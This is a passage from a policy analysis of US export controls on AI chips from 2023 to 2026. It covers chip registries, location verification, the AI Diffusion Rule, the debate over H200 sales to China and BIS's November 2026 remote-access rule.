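In 2023 CNAS asked Congress to provide about $57 million more a year, most of it for a modernization plan that CSIS had drawn up. In a 2025 study, Grunewald and Fist backed a White House request for $313 million, up from $191 million. Congress appropriated about $235 million for fiscal 2026, granting a little over a third of the increase the White House wanted. The White House made its request before the study came out, so the study can at most have given Congress another reason to approve the increase.

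Their other proposals were meant to get more out of a small agency. CNAS suggested in 2023 that BIS keep a registry of exported AI chips and inspect a random sample. The number of inspections needed for confidence p of catching at least one missing chip is

ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

where S is the number of controlled chips abroad and N is the number missing. With a million chips abroad and 10,000 missing, each random check has a 99 percent chance of landing on a chip that is still in place. After 229 checks, the chance of having missed every smuggled chip falls to 10 percent. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, and Fist and Grunewald put the cost of the full program at about $11 million.

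Large-scale smuggling is easier to detect. If 140,000 chips out of a million had gone missing, 16 random checks would have given the same confidence. BIS already carried out about 1,000 checks on buyers of all kinds of goods in 2021, but it had no list of chips to sample from.

The 2025 study included draft text for a BIS rule creating such a list. Anyone who moved more than 100 controlled items abroad, or sold them to a foreign owner, within three months would have to report each item's serial number, new owner and address. Grunewald and Fist adapted the wording from an existing rule on thermal cameras and argued that BIS could adopt it without a new law or more money. Senator Mitt Romney had raised a similar idea at a hearing in April 2024, and CNAS had filed comments with BIS in February 2024.

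BIS has not adopted the plan in general form. Its November 2026 rule comes closest, requiring exporters to report certain sales to American-owned buyers in five countries, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That requirement covers far fewer transactions than the plan would, and no public source traces it to CNAS.

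Analysts also wanted stricter checks on middlemen, including certification of distributors and logistics firms. Nvidia designs perhaps 80 to 95 percent of AI chips, so it could get most of the trade to screen customers by refusing to supply distributors that didn't. Exporters have had little reason to look closely, because criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. Grunewald and Fist therefore proposed paying whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. A bipartisan Senate bill had already proposed this in April 2025, two months before their study.

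### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

The Malaysian broker's rented data center shows the problem with inspections that the owner can anticipate. Location verification, which uses technical checks to confirm that an exported chip is still where its seller said it would be, could replace many of those inspections.

In the version Grunewald and Fist favor, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. If the server were in Singapore, a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, could pass that test, but one in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, could not. Its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds, and its owner couldn't speed it up. The chip also has to sign its answer with a key that nobody can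 copy, or another computer near the server could answer in its place.

The method gives only a chip's approximate location, and it works poorly near a border. It also cannot find a chip that someone has disconnected from the internet. But when a chip stops responding, BIS has a serial number and a last known owner to investigate, which it rarely has now.

Nvidia has publicly objected on security grounds. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that in August 2025 the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." arguing that hackers would find them. This is a good argument against a switch that disables a chip remotely. It is weaker against location checks, which in Grunewald and Fist's design give the chip's maker no access to other data. They also stress that the owner decides when to answer, though an owner who would lose the right to buy more chips by refusing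 has little choice. Nvidia also has a commercial worry, since Chinese officials have warned it against building in tracking features.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the tracking bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him it was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia had already released software that could locate its chips, which supports his account. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the software as optional for customers.

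On November 30, 2026, days before Huang was due to face Congress, Nvidia made the location-tracking software compulsory for specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already ran on more than 100,000 chips and used reply times, among other data, to estimate their locations. BIS will be able to use the results in audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This makes it hard to keep calling the idea infeasible, although running the software on cooperative customers' chips is an easier test than using it against smugglers who are trying to defeat it.

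Location verification reached Congress in May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill would have required location verification within six months and made exporters tell BIS when a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern. The 2025 CNAS study came out a month later, so it cannot have inspired the bill. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, had published on the method in 2024. It is therefore plausible that the same circle of researchers influenced the bill, but the dates show only that some of their work came first.

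The House Foreign Affairs Committee weakened the bill before passing it in March 2026. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits." In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that periodic inspections need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. The objection is sound, and it is why CNAS wanted random, short-notice checks in 2023. Commerce could comply with the committee's version without requiring the location signals that made the proposal distinctive.

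In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed all three on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the measures needed from congressional leaders. As of early December the act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

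### The AI Diffusion Rule

While CNAS was proposing ways to track chips after their sale, the Biden administration tried to control how many went to each country. In January 2025, its last month in office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a tiered, worldwide licensing system for AI chips.

The United States and 18 close allies made up the top tier and could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and remained almost completely cut off. The middle tier included all other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP in total through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security standards could get more. Large American cloud providers could build abroad under a general authorization if they kept at least half their computing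 power at home and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

The White House said in a statement, which The FPS Review reproduced, that the rule was meant to thwart smuggling, close other loopholes and ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails."

The AI Diffusion Rule would have made smuggling through cloud companies much harder, because a front company in Malaysia could no longer have ordered tens of thousands of chips without a license. It would have done less to stop smuggling through shell companies, because it exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer from country limits and individual licenses. Many of the vendors in Grunewald and Fist's model sell fewer than that.

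Lennart Heim made the fullest case for the rule at RAND, a research institute that Matheny had led since leaving the White House in 2022. Heim argued that the United States and its allies could use their dominance in AI chips to demand better security from countries that wanted the chips, and to keep the largest AI systems in friendly countries. Few middle-tier countries were likely to need 50,000 advanced chips soon, and China could not yet offer them a comparable supply. He acknowledged that this advantage would shrink as Chinese production grew. His analysis explained a rule that BIS had already issued, so it is evidence that he agreed with the rule rather than that he influenced it.

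Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace worried about that shrinking advantage. A government that expects to hit an American limit in a few years has reason to look for another supplier now, even if the alternative is worse. Industry made the same argument more forcefully. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in February 2025 that the limits would make customers in friendly countries doubt their supply and turn to China. Nvidia and Oracle also attacked the rule, and all three companies stood to lose sales.

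The dispute depends on how many chips China could spare for other countries. In 2025 the answer was probably very few. Epoch AI's data, which Grunewald and Fist cite, show that developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips. While China's own companies preferred smuggled H100s, China was unlikely to supply a country like Poland. Heim therefore had the stronger argument about the near term. But data centers take years to plan, and the rule gave friendly governments reason to think Washington might ration their chips. That could do some damage even if Huawei had no chips ready in 2025.

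The rule was never tested, because in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months, leaving exporters unsure which parts still applied.

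BIS formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026, including the controls on AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It replaced limits on most of the world with license requirements for five countries where it saw a risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Grunewald and Fist had pointed out 17 months earlier that BIS could extend the controls to countries that smugglers commonly use, citing mainly Malaysia and Singapore. But Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, and that scandal explains the rule's timing better than a study from the previous year does.

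## Chip sales to China and remote access, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, while BIS pursued smugglers, the Trump administration was deciding which chips Nvidia could sell to China openly. The first was the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2023 thresholds. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recounts how the policy reversed within months. In January DeepSeek released a model that shook US stock markets, and in April the Commerce Department responded by requiring a license for the H20. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion. In July, after Jensen Huang met President Trump, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licenses. Chinese regulators then barred purchases of the chip.

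The debate soon moved to a much stronger chip. In August Trump said he might allow the sale to China of a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest chip generation, with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Press reports described a candidate called the B30A, with half the performance of the top Blackwell chip, the B300, at about half the price.

### How the Institute for Progress counted computing power

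In October, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy, opposed the sale. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argues that halving the chip would achieve little, because AI companies link thousands of chips together and a Chinese company could buy twice as many. It would pay double for networking and about a tenth more for servers, but less for energy. IFP estimated that the company would pay roughly 20 percent more in total than an American company for the same computing power.

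To estimate the effect on the two countries, IFP converted every chip into "B300 equivalents" by dividing its TPP by that of a B300, about 60,000. An H100 counts as roughly a quarter of one. IFP expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026, mostly in Taiwanese factories, and Chinese companies to produce 167,000. It assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips not sold to China, and that buyers in other countries would get the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, this gives

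US lead = (0.75 × 6,890,000) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

Every chip that reaches China adds to China's computing power and so narrows the US lead. If factories can't expand to meet the extra demand, it also leaves fewer chips for the United States.

| Policy | Chips that reach China | US lead if factories can expand | US lead if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without smuggling | None | 31 times | 31 times |
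| Ban with smuggling | 4 percent of planned American output | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| B30A sales, conservative case | 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| B30A sales, baseline case | 45 percent of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Sales by all American chip companies | 45 percent of planned American output | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

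(IFP gives 31 percent for one of the two cases in the last row, but only 45 percent reproduces its result.)

The arithmetic is correct, so the conclusions depend on the inputs. The 26 percent figure is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls, and the 45 percent figure comes from China's stockpiling of chipmaking equipment in 2024. Both reflect what Chinese companies might want to buy if BIS set no limit, not how many licenses BIS would grant.

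The smuggling figure comes from Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, which IFP scaled up to 2026. Smuggling on that scale alone reduces the American lead by almost two-thirds, before any legal sales. If smugglers moved only 15,000 chips in 2024, as the average in news reports suggests, the same method gives a lead of about 26.

The ratios also compare only one year's new chips, which exaggerates the gap between what the two countries own. IFP cites an estimate that the United States had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025. IFP also counts chips by buyer, so a data center in Malaysia that rents all its chips to a Chinese company adds to the total for America's partners.

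In November the administration decided against exporting the B30A, as IFP had advised. IFP's paper had come out only weeks before, so it could have influenced the decision. But a match between advice and decision is weak evidence of influence by itself, and Trump had already ruled out selling the full-strength Blackwell in August.

### The H200 decision and the dispute over Huawei

The next chip considered for sale to China was the H200, the best of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. It has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, but faster memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) came out on December 7, the day before the administration announced that it would allow the sales. The paper predicted the consequences of the sales but came too late to have much influence on the decision.

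Comparing a Blackwell chip with a Hopper chip is harder than comparing two Blackwells, because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit values and Hopper chips can't go below 8 bits. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H200 if both use 8-bit values, but 7.6 times as fast if the B300 uses 4-bit values. Its TPP is 3.8 times the H200's. Industry experts told IFP that AI companies weren't yet using 4-bit calculation to speed up training, so IFP gave results for both cases.

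IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 in 8-bit terms and 49 times as much in 4-bit terms. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that lead to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in 8-bit terms and between 2.1 and 6.7 times in 4-bit terms. IFP's summary gives 1.2 rather than 1.3 as the lowest figure. These leads are somewhat larger than in the B30A scenarios because H200s are worse value for training and because IFP assumed that China would spend less on subsidies for them.

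Both papers assume that American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration when it wrote the 2022 controls and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), tested that assumption after the H200 decision. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it could make. To be generous to Huawei, he doubled the highest public estimates of its production:

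| Year | Huawei's chips, generous case | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | about 5 percent |
| 2026 | 2 million | about 4 percent |
| 2027 | 4 million | about 2 percent |

The share falls even as the number of chips grows, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Under Huawei's plans, its 2026 chips would have a lower TPP than its best 2025 chip. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. He was defending a policy he had worked on, but he lists his assumptions, and Huawei would have to exceed them many times over to change the conclusion.

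Brookings had made the opposite case in August 2025, when the debate was still about the H20. It argued that if the United States deprived China of chips, Chinese companies and the government would invest more in Huawei. Huawei also sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and customers there might choose its data-center chips if those chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's. Brookings recommended letting American companies sell China "highly capable (though not the most capable) chips."

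American chip sales could slow Huawei if it is short of customers and money, but not if it is short of machines and memory, because then it already sells everything it can make. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 suggests that machines and memory are the main limit. IFP cites estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips come out of the factory working, against perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. It also calculated that China's memory production in 2026 would be enough for just 275,000 of Huawei's leading chips. Brookings doesn't estimate how much faster Huawei would grow under a ban.

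Brookings's argument is stronger over a longer period, because Huawei's software is unreliable and expert users would help fix it. IFP concedes in a footnote that a ban could push companies like DeepSeek into doing that work, though it thinks Beijing is already making them do it. IFP is also less certain about Beijing's intentions than it sounds. It treats China's ban on H20 purchases as a sign that China will protect Huawei whatever Washington sells, but also as a possible bargaining tactic that China would soon drop.

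The H200 decision came close to what Brookings had recommended, and McGuire says worry about Huawei was part of the reason for it. But Nvidia had been making the same argument with far more access to the president, so the match is only weak evidence that Brookings influenced the decision.

### The conditions for selling H200s

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review if the exporter met a list of conditions. The text cites no think tank, but several of the conditions closely match the analysts' concerns.

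| Condition | Concern it answers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Sales of Blackwells, since the B30A's TPP is about 30,000 | The H200's TPP is still almost ten times the 1,600 limit for dense chips |
| No delay to American orders and no loss of factory capacity for American users | IFP's warning about limited supply | BIS relies on the exporter's data, though it can check them |
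| China receives at most half the computing power that American customers have received from the same chip | IFP's and McGuire's warnings about volume | Past American purchases make room for new exports |
| No military users, including over a network | The military purchases found in "Silicon Twist" | The exporter may not know who the buyer's customers are |
| The buyer screens remote users, and the exporter lists those from China and seven other places | Access to chips through rentals | BIS learns who the users are mainly from the buyer |
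| An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment | Chips stronger than the license allows | The test can't show where a chip goes later |

The third condition matters most for the forecasts. IFP estimated that companies around the world would have installed about 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s by the end of 2025. Even if American customers had bought all of them, half would be only 1.78 million. Selling three million H200s in a year, as in McGuire's example, would therefore break the rule unless Americans kept buying millions of Hopper chips. IFP's scenarios of unlimited sales also assume more sales than the rule allows.

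The new policy covers exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, which addresses McGuire's worry that H200 sales would help Chinese cloud companies build data centers around the world. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had to restate in May that these companies need licenses, because the unfinished repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left this unclear. A Chinese company could apply for H200s to install in Shanghai with some hope of approval, but had little chance of getting them for a data center in Malaysia, though it could rent chips there from someone else.

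### Pressure through Congress

On January 12, three days before the H200 rule took effect, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22. BIS has held for nearly twenty years that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*. The bill would let BIS control foreigners' use of restricted chips through the cloud as well as shipments of the chips. Two Republican and two Democratic senators backed a Senate version, S. 3519.

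The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it later in January by 42 votes to 2. At a hearing that month, Matt Pottinger, a former Trump official who chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told the committee that H200 sales would strengthen China's military. Neither bill appears to have become law. The Chip Security Act, which covers location verification, has advanced separately as part of the defense bill.

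CSET and WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, gave supporters of such bills new evidence in 2026 with studies of Chinese military purchasing. The records show military organizations asking for American chips, which makes it hard to argue that they have no use for them. The records are weaker evidence of how much computing power the military has, because a unit may cancel an order, accept a substitute or fail to find a seller. CSET's earlier "Silicon Twist" counted contracts, which are better evidence of a sale, but found only 97 chips.

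The House vote on remote access shows that members broadly agreed the gap existed, but it doesn't show that any one institute persuaded them. Some analysts opposed closing the gap this way. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, written about an earlier round of bills, warned that such limits would probably hold back AI development in the United States too.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

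BIS issued its own rule on remote access on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The agency bypassed its old position on cloud computing by regulating the export of chips instead of the rental of computing power. Under the rule, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also applies when a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

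The limit equals about 760 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or roughly 200 B300s. That is far fewer than the 2,400 H100s in the order that The Information traced through Malaysia. A company at the limit could still repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in about five months.

BIS adds up the computing power within a single data center or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the limit by renting from several unlinked centers. It would struggle to train one large model over the slow connections between them, but it could easily run trained models.

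The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, and that the remote-access limit does not cover recommendation systems on shopping and social media sites. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

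Analysts had described the problem years earlier. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the Chinese company iFlyTek had used cloud providers to access A100s it could not buy. CNAS warned about rented chips in June 2023, and lawmakers proposed bills on the subject well before the 2026 House vote. BIS therefore had plenty of notice, but that doesn't explain why it chose November 2026 or a limit of 12,000,000.

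CSIS published its assessment, *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland 2026), on November 18. It covers the consequences for industry and competition with China. Like Allen's 2022 paper, it came out after the rule it discussed, so it could affect only a revision. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

Press reports tied the rule to Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that the rule followed "increased scrutiny over semiconductor exports." That scrutiny may well have sped up the rule, but it can't have been the origin. By late August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that officials were preparing such a rule and might show it to industry in September. A few days before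 the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had both ordered and written the rule. A fellow at CFR told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS may have been simply describing who did the work, or distancing itself from a rule that industry was likely to dislike. Either way, the analysts' influence is harder to trace, because an argument that reached BIS may not have reached the people who wrote the rule. BIS didn't say in the release whose research they used.
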